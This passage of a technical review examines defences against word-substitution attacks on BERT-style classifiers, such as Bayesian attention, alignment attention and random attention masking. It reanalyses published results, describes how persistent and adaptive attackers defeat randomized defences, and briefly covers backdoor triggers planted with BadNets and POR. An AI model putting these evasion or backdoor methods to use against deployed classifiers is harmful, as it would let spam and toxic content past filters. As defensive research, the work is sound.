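| Deterministic | 86.5 | 54.5 | 75.8 | 90.8 | 92.4 |
| BAM | 88.5 | 55.8 | 76.2 | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| BABN | 89.2 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 91.2 | 93.1 |

(The CoLA scores are presumably GLUE's usual measure for that task, a correlation coefficient multiplied by 100, rather than percentages of correct answers.)

Zhang and colleagues then attacked every model with TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE, using TextAttack's default settings and a maximum text length of 512. They report making 1,000 attacks on each model.

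### Results

The table gives failed-attack rates in percent, so higher is better for the defender.

| Attack | Dataset | Deterministic | BAM | BABN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | MRPC | 6.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| | CoLA | 2.6 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| | RTE | 16.2 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| | QQP | 25.4 | 28.7 | 33.7 |
| | SST-2 | 7.0 | 12.5 | 16.4 |
| | Average | 11.5 | 13.7 (printed as 12.5) | 15.8 |
| TextBugger | MRPC | 10.6 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
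| | CoLA | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.6 |
| | RTE | 19.9 | 21.0 | 21.4 |
| | QQP | 30.1 | 32.5 | 35.8 |
| | SST-2 | 40.1 | 51.7 | 55.5 |
| | Average | 23.5 | 26.4 | 28.0 |
| BAE | MRPC | 44.8 | 48.6 | 50.4 |
| | CoLA | 4.9 | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| | RTE | 35.6 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
| | QQP | 48.8 | 42.2 | 42.8 |
| | SST-2 | 13.9 | 22.8 | 25.7 |
| | Average | 29.6 | 31.0 | 32.4 |

BABN is a modest improvement over deterministic attention, but most attacks still succeed against it. On average, TextFooler flips 84.2% of BABN's correct answers, TextBugger 72.0% and BAE 67.6%, compared with 88.5%, 76.5% and 70.4% for deterministic attention.

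BABN does better than deterministic attention in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Two of the three exceptions are small differences on MRPC. The other is QQP under BAE, where the failed-attack rate drops from 48.8% to 42.8%. BAM's rate drops slightly more in the same comparison, and Zhang and colleagues do not discuss why.

Nearly two thirds of BABN's total gain comes from SST-2, where the rate rises by 9.4 points under TextFooler, 15.4 under TextBugger and 11.8 under BAE. The largest single gain is the one under TextBugger, which misspells words as well as replacing them. Without SST-2, the average gain falls from 4.3 to 3.0 points under TextFooler, from 4.5 to 1.7 under TextBugger and from 2.8 to 0.5 under BAE.

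Multiplying by clean accuracy gives a rough estimate of each model's SST-2 accuracy under attack. Under TextFooler, accuracy is about 6.5% for the deterministic model and about 15.3% for BABN. Under TextBugger, the figures are 37% and 52%, a difference that would be useful in practice.

Nearly every TextFooler and BAE attack on CoLA succeeds, but these results are hard to interpret because replacing a word can easily make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. The model is then right to change its answer, yet the attack still counts as a success. None of the three attacks has a filter that checks whether the correct CoLA answer has changed.

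BAM's printed average under TextFooler is 12.5, but its five figures average 13.7. The printed number is the same as BAM's SST-2 result, so it may be a copying error. The other eight averages are correct. The mistake makes BABN's lead over BAM under TextFooler look like 3.3 points instead of 2.2, which exaggerates the benefit of learning the spread of the weights rather than setting it by hand.

### How reliable the differences are

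Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error for the attacks, but it is possible to estimate the part that comes from testing a limited number of texts. If two models have failed-attack rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n_1$ and $n_2$ attacks, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Differences of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance. For SST-2 under TextFooler, with 1,000 attacks on each model, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the gain of 9.4 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

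However, it is unclear how there could have been 1,000 attacks on each model. An attack needs a labelled text that the model classifies correctly. The deterministic model correctly classifies about 210 of the 277 texts in RTE's validation set and about 353 of the 408 in MRPC's. Even for SST-2, the number is only about 806. GLUE does not publish the labels for most of its test sets, although MRPC's 1,725 test pairs are an exception.

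The researchers may have set 1,000 as an upper limit, attacked some texts more than once, or used training texts. Using training texts would be the most serious problem, because the results would then describe the models' robustness on examples they had already learned. The next table therefore gives the standard errors both for 1,000 attacks and for one attack on each validation text that the model gets right. (The second range for CoLA assumes that the models classify about 80% of its sentences correctly. For QQP, the validation set is large enough for 1,000 attacks.)

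| Dataset | BABN's gain: TextFooler | TextBugger | BAE | Standard error, 1,000 attacks | Standard error, validation texts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | −0.3 | −1.1 | +5.6 | 1.1–2.2 | 1.8–3.7 |
| CoLA | +2.5 | +0.8 | +2.2 | 0.9–1.7 | 0.9–1.8 |
| RTE | +1.5 | +1.5 | +0.3 | 1.7–2.1 | 3.6–4.7 |
| QQP | +8.3 | +5.7 | −6.0 | 2.0–2.2 | 2.0–2.2 |
| SST-2 | +9.4 | +15.4 | +11.8 | 1.4–2.2 | 1.6–2.5 |

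The RTE results are consistent with no effect. So is MRPC's gain of 5.6 points under BAE, if the attacks used only the validation set. The SST-2 gains and QQP's gain under TextFooler are clear whether or not the attacks used only that set. QQP's loss under BAE is about as well supported as its gain under TextBugger, so if the gain is counted, the loss should be too. These standard errors are probably a little too large, because attacks on the same texts tend to succeed or fail together across models.

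More seriously, the calculation ignores differences between training runs. Fine-tuning the same network twice, with the examples in a different order, can give models that differ in robustness. Zhang and colleagues ran the accuracy tests five times but report only one set of attack results. Since the three attacks on a dataset presumably target the same fine-tuned models, an unusually robust BABN model or an unusually weak deterministic one on SST-2 would favour BABN in all three comparisons.

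It is therefore safer to treat these results as five comparisons than as fifteen. Averaged over the three attacks, BABN gains 1.4 points on MRPC, 1.8 on CoLA, 1.1 on RTE, 2.7 on QQP and 12.2 on SST-2. If BABN made no difference, all five differences would be positive about one time in 32. This is reasonable evidence that BABN helps somewhat, but it gives little idea of how much it would help on a new dataset.

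### Better training or unpredictable answers

Even if the gain is real, its cause is unclear from the paper. Zhang and colleagues used mean weights for their accuracy tests but do not state whether the models used mean or sampled weights during the attacks.

It is unclear whether the attacked models used mean or sampled weights. According to the appendix, the attacks used the same models and training procedures as the accuracy tests, which suggests that the researchers gave TextAttack the same deterministic, mean-weight models. But they explain the results by saying that random connections make it harder to find a successful change, which fits sampled weights better. The code would settle the question, but there seems to be no public code for BABN, though Fan and colleagues released code for BAM.

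This leaves two explanations for the gain. One is that better training makes the parameters less sensitive to small changes in the text, which could help with either kind of weights. The other, which requires sampled weights, is that noisy confidence scores lead the attack to make worse choices.

In the earlier worked example, deleting "perfect" lowered the model's confidence by 0.41, deleting "performance" by 0.05 and deleting "actor" by 0.02. Suppose random attention adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to each confidence score. The attack would then rank "actor" above "performance" about 24% of the time, but it would almost always rank "perfect" first. Noise of this size does little to protect a text whose label depends on one obvious word. It also rarely affects the choice of substitute. The attack would wrongly choose "flawless" (confidence 0.97) over "ideal" (0.88) less than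 2% of the time.

Noise can also help the attacker. An attack stops as soon as one altered text gets a wrong answer, and it may try dozens of them. If random sampling gives each altered text a 2% chance of a wrong answer, the chance of at least one in 50 tries is 64%. TextAttack would record a success even if the model classified that text correctly on nearly every fresh draw. Sampled weights could therefore raise or lower the measured failed-attack rate.

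Several experiments could separate the two explanations:

| Experiment | Result if the cause is better training | Result if the cause is unpredictable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the same trained model with mean weights | The gain remains | The gain disappears |
| Resubmit a successful altered text | It usually works again | It often fails on a fresh draw |
| Submit texts prepared on another model | Fewer of them work | Little changes |
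| Compare models with more and less noise | More noise during the attack need not help | Gains appear only where there is enough noise |
| Improve training without any randomness | Similar gains are possible | There is no gain |

Zhang and colleagues report none of the first three. They also don't give query counts, which might have shown whether the attacks had to search longer. The BAM results and a second 2021 paper provide some indirect evidence on the last two.

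The choice also affects how long the protection would last. An attacker can average away noise by repeating queries, but averaging doesn't help against a model that training has made more robust.

### What the BAM results suggest

BAM is informative because its researchers set the amount of noise by hand, and it differs greatly between datasets. Zhang and colleagues do not list the settings they used for BAM. Their clean accuracies on MRPC, CoLA, RTE and SST-2 are identical to the ones Fan and colleagues had published, however, so they probably used the same settings, or even the same models. If so, BAM's gains under attack have no visible connection to the amount of noise:

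| Dataset | Spread of BAM's unnormalized weights | BAM's average gain over the three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 12% | +0.2 points |
| MRPC | 1.3% | +0.9 points |
| RTE | 0.1% | +1.1 points |
| QQP | 0.1% | −0.3 points |
| SST-2 | 0.1% | +8.7 points |

BAM hardly helps on CoLA, where the attention weights vary the most. On SST-2 the weights vary by about a tenth of a percent, which should barely change the model's confidence, yet BAM achieves 71% of BABN's total gain there. Unpredictable answers are therefore very unlikely to explain BAM's gains.

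Training under noise isn't a good explanation either, because the noise on SST-2 was just as small during training. What remains is the other thing BAM adds, the penalty for departing from the prior. When $k$ is fixed and $\lambda = \exp(\Phi)/\Gamma(1+1/k)$, the part of the KL formula that depends on the attention score $\Phi$ reduces to

$$-\alpha\Phi + \beta\exp(\Phi)$$

This is smallest when $\exp(\Phi) = \alpha/\beta$, the mean of the gamma prior. With a very large $k$, BAM is thus ordinary attention plus a regularizer, a penalty added during training to discourage extreme solutions. This penalty pulls every unnormalized weight towards a value computed from the keys. BABN has the same kind of penalty.

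Fan and colleagues tested the effects of the noise and the penalty separately, but measured only accuracy. On Cora, where the model classifies the nodes of a citation network, ordinary attention scored 83.00%, BAM without the penalty 83.39%, and full BAM 83.81%. On PubMed, another citation dataset, the scores were 77.26%, 78.50% and 78.82%. The noise and the penalty each improved accuracy on both datasets. Running the same comparison under TextFooler would show whether the penalty alone accounts for the gain on SST-2.

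The BAM results do not rule out a role for randomness in BABN. BABN learns a separate spread for every pair of tokens and beats BAM by an average of 1.7 points across the 15 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues do not report how large those spreads are on the five attacked datasets. In the example they plot, a question about an image, the attention weights mostly have low uncertainty, except those for the word "ball".

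### Alignment Attention

Three of BABN's four authors also worked on a method without random attention weights. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment Attention by Matching Key and Query Distributions*, added a regularizer to fine-tuning and ran the same three attacks on ALBERT-base with the same five datasets.

A transformer produces queries and keys with separate matrices, so the two sets of vectors can end up in different regions of the space. The researchers suspected that this puts some tokens' keys and queries unnecessarily far apart. Alignment Attention adds a penalty for the mismatch between the two sets within each head to the usual training for correct answers.

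One version measures the mismatch with a discriminator $D$, a small network that tries to tell queries from keys:

$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log D(q)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{k}\big[\log(1-D(k))\big]$$

Here $D(q)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a vector $q$ is a query, and $G$ stands for the matrices that produce the queries and keys. Training improves the discriminator while adjusting the matrices to make queries and keys harder to tell apart. If the queries and keys have the same distribution, the discriminator can do no better than chance. This version is called AA-GAN, after generative adversarial networks, which use the same kind of training to produce images.

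The other version that the researchers attacked, AA-CT, uses conditional transport. It matches each query with the keys, giving more weight to similar keys, and applies a penalty that grows with the angle between the query and key vectors after a learned transformation. It then does the same from keys to queries and averages the two penalties.

As intended, the penalty reduced the distance between the key and query distributions, which fell from 0.057 to 0.0038 on MRPC by a standard measure. The penalty applies only during training, and the finished model uses ordinary deterministic attention.

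These are the failed-attack rates in percent:

| Attack | Attention | MRPC | CoLA | RTE | QQP | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | AA-GAN | 8.4 | 7.1 | 14.2 | 31.2 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| | AA-CT | 8.7 | 6.9 | 15.3 | 32.1 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| TextBugger | AA-GAN | 12.6 | 22.4 | 20.7 | 36.0 | 56.1 | 29.6 |
| | AA-CT | 13.1 | 20.9 | 21.0 | 36.5 | 57.6 | 29.8 |
| BAE | AA-GAN | 44.2 | 7.3 | 35.8 | 46.5 | 17.8 | 30.3 |
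| | AA-CT | 45.3 | 6.7 | 36.3 | 49.4 | 17.5 | 31.0 |

AA-CT gains an average of 3.9 points over deterministic attention across the 15 comparisons, and BABN gains 3.8. AA-CT does better against TextBugger (29.8% compared with 28.0%), while BABN does better against BAE (32.4% compared with 31.0%) and very slightly better against TextFooler. AA-CT beats deterministic attention in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and its gain depends less on SST-2 than BABN's does, although SST-2 still provides about half of it.

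A model can therefore get a gain of this size without any randomness in its attention. BABN's gain may still come from its "stochastic connections", but this makes the attack results weaker evidence that it does.

The largest difference in BABN's favour is on SST-2 under BAE, where its failed-attack rate is 25.7% and AA-CT's is 17.5%. The penalty that BABN shares with BAM seems a more likely cause than randomness, because BAM reaches 22.8% with almost no randomness.

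The two methods also have similar effects on accuracy outside the attacks. Both papers include BERT and RoBERTa, a more heavily trained relative of BERT, but only in tests on unfamiliar data. On commonsense questions from a harder dataset than the one used for training, BERT-base scored 34.5% with deterministic attention, 36.2% with BABN and 36.3% with AA-CT. RoBERTa-base scored 41.7%, 43.1% and 42.9%, respectively. If BABN used mean weights here, as in the other accuracy tests, its training improved the parameters in a way that does not rely on sampling. It is unknown whether this carries over to attacks on BERT or RoBERTa.

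Alignment Attention is not an independent replication, however, because Zhang and colleagues evidently reused the BABN paper's measurements for deterministic attention. The two papers' results for it match to the last digit on all 15 comparisons. If the deterministic model for SST-2 was unusually fragile, BAM, BABN and both versions of Alignment Attention would all look better than they are. All four show their largest average gains on SST-2, which could be due to a fragile deterministic model or to SST-2 benefiting most from regularization.

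The training settings make the second possibility plausible too. Dropout, a common regularizer, switches off random parts of a network during training. On SST-2, CoLA and MRPC, the researchers turned dropout off in every layer except the final classification layer, and on SST-2 they trained for about ten passes through the data. Almost any added regularizer might have helped a model trained this way. Comparing the stochastic model with a deterministic baseline that uses ordinary dropout would test this.

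The most direct test of the two explanations would be to attack one trained BABN model twice, first with mean weights and then with sampled ones. This test would need no new training, but nobody appears to have published it.

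## Randomly masking attention

Dynamic attention adds randomness to an already trained model, which allows a test much like the one missing for BABN. In *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention*, Shen, Pu and colleagues (2023) attacked the same trained models with the defence switched on and off. The parameters are identical in both cases, so any difference in the results must come from how the model runs.

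In each layer, dynamic attention finds the tokens that receive the most attention and blocks or weakens a random number of them. The researcher sets a fixed rule for this randomness by hand, whereas BABN learns how widely each weight should vary.

### Why mask the most-attended tokens

Shen and colleagues suspected that word-substitution attacks work by drawing a model's attention to the wrong words. To test this, they reran altered texts that had fooled BERT, replacing the attention weights in every layer with the ones BERT had computed for the original text. The values, which carry the content of each token, still came from the altered text.

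On fine-tuned BERT, restoring the attention corrected 87.0% of the successful adversarial texts from TextBugger, 90.6% from TextFooler and 87.3% from PWWS, an average of 88%. The average was 80% with prefix-tuning, which freezes BERT's parameters and trains only extra vectors in every layer. It was 97% with prompt-tuning, which adds trained vectors only to the input.

These results suggest that most of the attacks would have failed if they had changed only the values and not the attention weights. But the samples were probably small. The three percentages for fine-tuned BERT match 20 out of 23, 29 out of 32 and 48 out of 55 texts, although multiples of those numbers would also fit. The test also left out texts whose tokens did not line up one-to-one with the original, which probably excluded many of TextBugger's misspellings.

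A more basic limitation is that the restored weights contain information about the original text, which a real defence does not have. The test shows that the right attention weights would fix most errors, but it does not show that masking the most-attended tokens brings the weights closer to the right ones. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that these tokens are also likely to be important in normal texts.

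### The masking rule

For each layer, the procedure is:

1. Compute the attention weights $A_t[i,j]$ in the usual way, where $t$ is the head, $i$ the token that attends and $j$ the token it attends to.
2. Add up the weights that each token $j$ receives, over all heads and all attending tokens, and rank the tokens by this total. The ranking skips special tokens, such as the ones BERT adds at the beginning and end of a text.
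3. Draw a whole number $m$ at random, usually between 10% and 20% of the number of tokens in the text. Each layer gets its own draw, and all the draws change on every run.
4. Multiply the weights of the top $m$ tokens by a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and leave the others alone:

$$A'_t[i,j] = \begin{cases} \beta\,A_t[i,j] & \text{if token } j \text{ is among the top } m \\ A_t[i,j] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

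With $\beta = 0$, the setting for fine-tuned and prefix-tuned BERT, other tokens receive nothing from the masked ones. A masked token's own representation still carries over, because each layer adds its output to the representation from the layer below. The formula does not rescale the remaining weights, so they no longer add up to 1. In the earlier example with weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and values of 4 and −2, masking the first token would change the output from 2.4 to −0.5.

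One of the published examples is a product review of 36 tokens. The attack changed "Great" to "Grande", "Does" to "Ne" and "love" to "iike". For a text of this length, $m$ is drawn from the whole numbers 3 to 7. In layer 22, $m$ was 7 and the masked tokens included "Grande". In layer 24, $m$ was 6 and they included "ii", a piece of "iike". Many of the other masked tokens were punctuation marks. The model then classified the review correctly.

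Dynamic attention combines a fixed change to the model with some random variation around it. In any one layer of this example, it masks the top three tokens on every run, the fourth on 80% of runs, the seventh on 20% and the eighth never. Only the masking of tokens near the cut-off varies between runs, although a different draw in one layer can change the ranking in the next. Shen and colleagues say they added the variation because masking a fixed number of tokens only increased the number of queries an attack needed, but they don't give figures for this.

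### Results when the attacker queries the model

The main target was BERT-large, which has 24 layers and 336 million parameters. The researchers also attacked a version of GPT-2 they had fine-tuned as a classifier. The datasets were Amazon product reviews (positive or negative), Twitter posts (toxic or not) and Enron emails (spam or not). Each experiment used 1,000 texts and three attacks: TextBugger, TextFooler and PWWS. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave the wrong label with confidence above 0.6, so these success rates are hard to compare with those in other papers.

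Shen and colleagues used test-time dropout as the comparison defence, with the same 10% rate as in training. Dropout normally runs only during training, but this defence keeps it on when the network is in use. *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposed this for networks in general.

These are TextFooler's success rates in percent, so lower is better for the defender:

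| Model and data | No defence | Masking | Dropout | Masking and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT, Amazon | 47.5 | 52.9 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Prefix-tuned BERT, Amazon | 78.5 | 67.3 | 53.2 | 59.9 |
| Prompt-tuned BERT, Amazon | 77.7 | 65.6 | 75.2 | 75.9 |
| GPT-2, Amazon | 75.9 | 78.7 | 54.8 | 58.2 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, Twitter | 41.7 | 45.3 | 49.2 | 46.6 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, Enron | 44.0 | 16.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 |

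Across all three attacks, random masking lowered the attack success rate in 11 of 18 comparisons and raised it in 7. Dropout lowered it in 15 and did better than masking in 13. Random masking is therefore an unreliable defence against an attacker who can query the model, and dropout, which is simpler, usually works better.

The large improvement on Enron is hard to explain. Both defences cut the success rate by about two thirds there, so the improvement probably has little to do with attention in particular. TextFooler needed 1,707 queries per text on the undefended Enron model, compared with 379 on the Amazon one. A longer search gives noise more chances to mislead the attack, which may be part of the reason.

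Masking slowed attacks. On fine-tuned BERT, TextFooler's queries per text rose from 379 to 651 with masking and 745 with dropout. Masking had little effect on clean accuracy, which was almost unchanged on Amazon (93.0% and 93.1%) and fell from 98.3% to 96.7% on Enron.

Two established defences did no better on the fine-tuned Amazon model. Adversarial training, which adds attacked texts to the training data, raised TextFooler's success rate to 53.7%. An information-bottleneck layer, meant to filter out unreliable features of the text, raised it to 49.7%.

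### Texts that fool the model once

As the previous section explained, a query attack on a randomized model can count as a success because its text fooled the model once by chance, even though the same text may rarely fool it again.

Shen and colleagues tested whether successful adversarial texts would work again by submitting each one a second time, with a new random mask. Of the TextFooler texts that had fooled the masked version of fine-tuned BERT, only 24.8% fooled it again. Since the attack had succeeded on 52.9% of the texts, about 13% of all attacked texts fooled the model both times. The undefended model is deterministic, so the 47.5% of texts that fooled it would all do so again.

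The same calculation for the other models gives these percentages of attacked texts that fooled the model twice:

| Model and data | Masking | Dropout | Masking and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT, Amazon | 13.1 | 11.9 | 6.6 |
| Prefix-tuned BERT, Amazon | 27.1 | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| Prompt-tuned BERT, Amazon | 33.7 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-2, Amazon | 16.2 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, Twitter | 27.8 | 24.0 | 20.0 |
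| Fine-tuned BERT, Enron | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

By this measure, all three randomized versions are a clear improvement on no defence.

The appropriate measure depends on what the attacker needs. If a spammer develops an email by querying a copy of a filter and then sends the result once to someone the filter protects, the second table better reflects the spammer's chances. If every query is a real message, one lucky run is enough to get spam through, so the first table is more relevant. An attacker could also resubmit each successful text a few times and keep only the ones that work repeatedly, but the standard attacks do not do this.

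### Ten tries

An attacker may also be able to submit the same text repeatedly until the model misclassifies it. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor". If a randomized model has probability $p$ of classifying a text correctly on each independent run, it has probability $p^N$ of doing so $N$ times in a row. With $p = 0.9$, the chance of ten correct classifications in a row is only about 35%. For a deterministic model, $p$ is either 0 or 1, so repeating the query makes no difference.

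Lucas and colleagues tested this on an image classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of each picture. They compared it with a version that used the same noise every time. As the number of tries increased, the randomized version became less accurate than the fixed one.

Shen and colleagues ran a similar test with text. They prepared altered texts on the undefended model using TextFooler, then submitted each one to the defended models ten times. A text succeeded if it fooled the model at least once. The table gives success rates in percent for one try and for ten:

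| Model and data | Masking, 1 try | Masking, 10 tries | Dropout, 1 try | Dropout, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT, Amazon | 33.5 | 47.5 | 46.6 | 93.2 |
| Prefix-tuned BERT, Amazon | 38.7 | 55.4 | 56.2 | 98.9 |
| Prompt-tuned BERT, Amazon | 43.2 | 56.4 | 47.7 | 79.8 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, Twitter | 62.7 | 81.5 | 69.6 | 99.0 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, Enron | 37.8 | 59.5 | 39.2 | 68.2 |

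Dropout's protection against these texts almost disappears on the Amazon reviews, except with prompt-tuning. Masking keeps much more of its protection. If every text had the same 33.5% chance of fooling the masked model on each run, 98% would fool it within ten tries, but only 47.5% did. The masked model must therefore give most of these texts the same answer nearly every time, and that answer is correct for about half of them.

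This implies that masking's protection against prepared texts comes mainly from its fixed part. Masking the most-attended tokens turns BERT into a somewhat different model, and many texts that fool BERT do not fool the masked model. The randomness adds less protection, and it lets a persistent attacker succeed in some additional cases.

Almost any different model might stop adversarial texts as well as masking does. In a preliminary test, Shen and colleagues trained two ordinary models on the same data and found that 41.3% of the TextFooler texts that fooled one Amazon model also fooled the other, compared with 33.5% for masking. On Enron, the figure was 29.5%, compared with 37.8% for masking. If these were fine-tuned BERT models like those in the main tests, retraining BERT would have stopped more of the Enron texts than masking did.

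*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises researchers to attack a randomized defence with its random numbers held constant, then gradually restore the randomness and see whether the attack's success rate falls. This simple test would separate the effects of the fixed and random parts, but Shen and colleagues don't report it. *ProTransformer* (2024), by Hou, Gao and colleagues, provides other evidence that changing attention can help without random masking. They replaced the attention step in trained models with one designed to be less sensitive to altered tokens, and report improvements under TextFooler of 19.5% for BERT and 28.3% for ALBERT without further training.

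The stability results also indicate how much noise a query attack faces. When Shen and colleagues ran the masked version of fine-tuned BERT 100 times on each text, the standard deviation of its confidence averaged 0.027 for unaltered Amazon texts and 0.104 for successful TextFooler texts. With dropout, the figures were 0.029 and 0.374. The figures for unaltered texts are close to the 0.03 in the previous section's invented example, where noise seldom changed which word the attack chose first. Both defences thus add little noise at the start of a search and more once the text is close to fooling the model.

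### Whether every state must be robust

Shen and colleagues explain the mixed query results in terms of a randomized model's states, the different versions of it that the random draws can produce. They argue that such a model is robust to a change only if all its states are. Its "robustness space" is therefore the intersection of all the states' spaces, which they say must be smaller than the original model's.

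The first step is correct for an attacker with unlimited tries, who needs to fool only one state. The second step does not follow, because the size of an intersection is limited only by the sets that form it, and the original model is not normally one of the states. For any text of at least ten tokens, the usual rule masks at least one token in every layer, while the original masks none. All the masked states could therefore resist a change that fools the original. The results for ten tries suggest this is common, because 52.5% of the texts that had fooled the original Amazon model failed all ten times against the masked one.

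If an attacker has only one try, the relevant measure is the share of states that a text fools, rather than the intersection. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier can outperform it. But Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that later attacks broke the practical defence that Pinot and colleagues built on this idea.

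Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when choosing at random between two classifiers helps. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool the first and the second. Let $P(R)$ be the share on which some changes fool the first and others fool the second, but no single change fools both. If the defender picks each classifier half the time, the attacker's best success rate on one try is

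$$\eta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - P(R)\big)$$

This is lower than both $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ if and only if $P(R) > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$. Suppose an attacker can fool each classifier on 50% of texts, and 20% of texts are in $R$. Randomizing lowers the success rate to 40%, because on the texts in $R$ the attacker has to guess which classifier will answer. If the attacker can instead fool the second classifier on 80% of texts, randomizing gives a success rate of 55%, so the defender should use only the first.

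Dbouk and Shanbhag add that $P(R)$ is hard to make large, because changes that fool one network often fool others. The masked states of one BERT model differ only in how many tokens they mask, so they probably share many weaknesses. An attacker can also remove the benefit of randomness by trying repeatedly, since a text that fools one of two equally likely classifiers will fail ten times in a row less than 0.1% of the time.

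Shen and colleagues supported their argument with an experiment on 200 Amazon texts. They added random noise to the vectors of 10% of the tokens in each text, made 500 noisy copies, and counted the text as robust only if the model classified every copy correctly. On average, masking preserved 98% of the original model's robustness, while dropout preserved 83%.

The design of this test partly determines its result. A randomized model makes a new random draw for each copy, so it has 500 chances to make a mistake. A text with a 0.1% chance of error on each run would fail the test 39% of the time. Random noise is also a poor substitute for an attack that searches for the most damaging words. The 98% figure is reasonable evidence that masking leaves the model's answers stable, but it cannot explain why TextFooler's success rate rose on some models and fell on others. Lucky runs and the lack of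 masking during training could both contribute to the rises.

### Two adaptive attacks

Shen and colleagues also designed two attacks for someone who knows about the masking. Both add a filter to the usual word search:

- The first accepts an altered text only if its most-attended tokens are nearly the same as those of the original text. Masking is then less likely to remove the words that do the damage.
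- The second accepts an altered text only if attention is spread evenly over the tokens, so that the damaging words do not stand out in the ranking.

The attacker prepares texts on a local model, which may or may not use masking, and submits the ones that fool it to the masked target. These results are for TextFooler on fine-tuned BERT. The last column, the product of the other two, is the share of all attacked texts that fool both models.

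| Local model | Attack | Local success (%) | Transfer success (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | Standard | 47.5 | 34.2 | 16.3 |
| | Similar attention | 29.5 | 37.5 | 11.0 |
| | Even attention | 6.9 | 55.2 | 3.8 |
| Masking | Standard | 52.9 | 22.2 | 11.8 |
| | Similar attention | 30.1 | 23.3 | 7.0 |
| | Even attention | 9.7 | 44.4 | 4.3 |

The filters make the texts that pass more likely to transfer, but they reject so many candidates that the attacker has fewer successes overall. Shen and colleagues conclude that dynamic attention still works against adaptive attacks. They also write that the filters failed to raise transfer success from the unmasked model on prefix-tuned and prompt-tuned BERT, but in their own results the even-attention attack raised it from 40.3% to 50.9% on the first and from 42.3% to 55.1% on the second.

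These adaptive attacks are weak because they can only discard options that the standard attack already has, and neither searches for texts that fool the model across many draws, for example by averaging repeated answers. The paper's appendix suggests that an attacker could also easily improve the attack by continuing to change words after the label flips, until the local model is very confident in the wrong answer. Of the texts that had fooled the unmasked model with a confidence above 0.95, 42.6% also fooled the masked one, compared with only 13.1% of those with a confidence below 0.65.

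Small differences in these results deserve little weight because the reported figures are inconsistent. The standard transfer rate is 34.2% in this experiment, 33.5% in the main results and 30.8% in conference slides by Shen and colleagues. TextFooler's success rate against the masked version of prefix-tuned BERT is 67.3% in the main results but 48.8% in the adaptive experiment. The 48.8% figure matches TextBugger's result, so it may be a copying error.

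### Translation, summarization and backdoors

Attacks on text generation tend to change less important parts of a text, such as adverbs and verb tenses. Shen and colleagues therefore adjusted the rule for T5, which processes text with an encoder and generates output with a decoder. In the encoder, the rule leaves attention to the top 10% of tokens unchanged and multiplies attention to the tokens ranked below them by 0.6, down to a random cut-off between 30% and 50% of the text. Applying the rule in the decoder as well made the output under attack worse.

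The attacker used the undefended model to prepare the altered texts. Outputs are scored with BLEU, from 0 to 1, against the undefended model's output for the unaltered text, so the undefended model scores 1 on unaltered texts.

| Task | Defence | Unaltered | TextBugger | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | None | 1.00 | 0.470 | 0.481 |
| | Masking | 0.82 | 0.491 | 0.519 |
| | Dropout | 0.62 | 0.398 | 0.395 |
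| English to German | None | 1.00 | 0.386 | 0.372 |
| | Masking | 0.88 | 0.422 | 0.419 |
| | Dropout | 0.65 | 0.284 | 0.343 |
| Summarization | None | 1.00 | 0.616 | 0.534 |
| | Masking | 0.81 | 0.628 | 0.577 |
| | Dropout | 0.61 | 0.501 | 0.484 |

Masking improved the scores under attack by 0.01 to 0.05, while dropout made all of them worse. These gains are small compared with the changes masking makes to the output for unaltered texts, though a different translation is not necessarily worse. The gains are also uncertain, because the appendix gives the undefended model's summarization score under TextFooler as 0.631 instead of 0.534, a gap more than twice as large as masking's gain.

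Masking gave a clearer result against one type of backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training to make the model give a chosen answer. Shen and colleagues used BadNets to plant triggers in the Amazon training data. The triggers always worked on the undefended model but less than 10% of the time with masking, while dropout was ineffective. Against POR, which plants triggers before fine-tuning by tying them to particular internal representations, masking weakened only some of the nine triggers. This fits the idea that masking should help most when the harmful token receives a lot of attention.

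### HackAttend and S-Attend

*Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention* (Liong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used masking as an attack. Its method, HackAttend, leaves the text unchanged and blocks connections between pairs of tokens inside the model. It ranks the layers, and then the heads within each layer, by how far the model's confidence falls when it masks them completely. Within a chosen head, it computes how strongly each connection affects the model's error and blocks the 1% with the largest effect. It works through the ranked layers and heads until the label changes.

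An attacker would need to control the model's internal calculations to do this, so it is a way to study attention rather than a realistic threat. Liong and colleagues attacked BERT-base on four tasks, and also tried choosing the layers, heads and connections at random:

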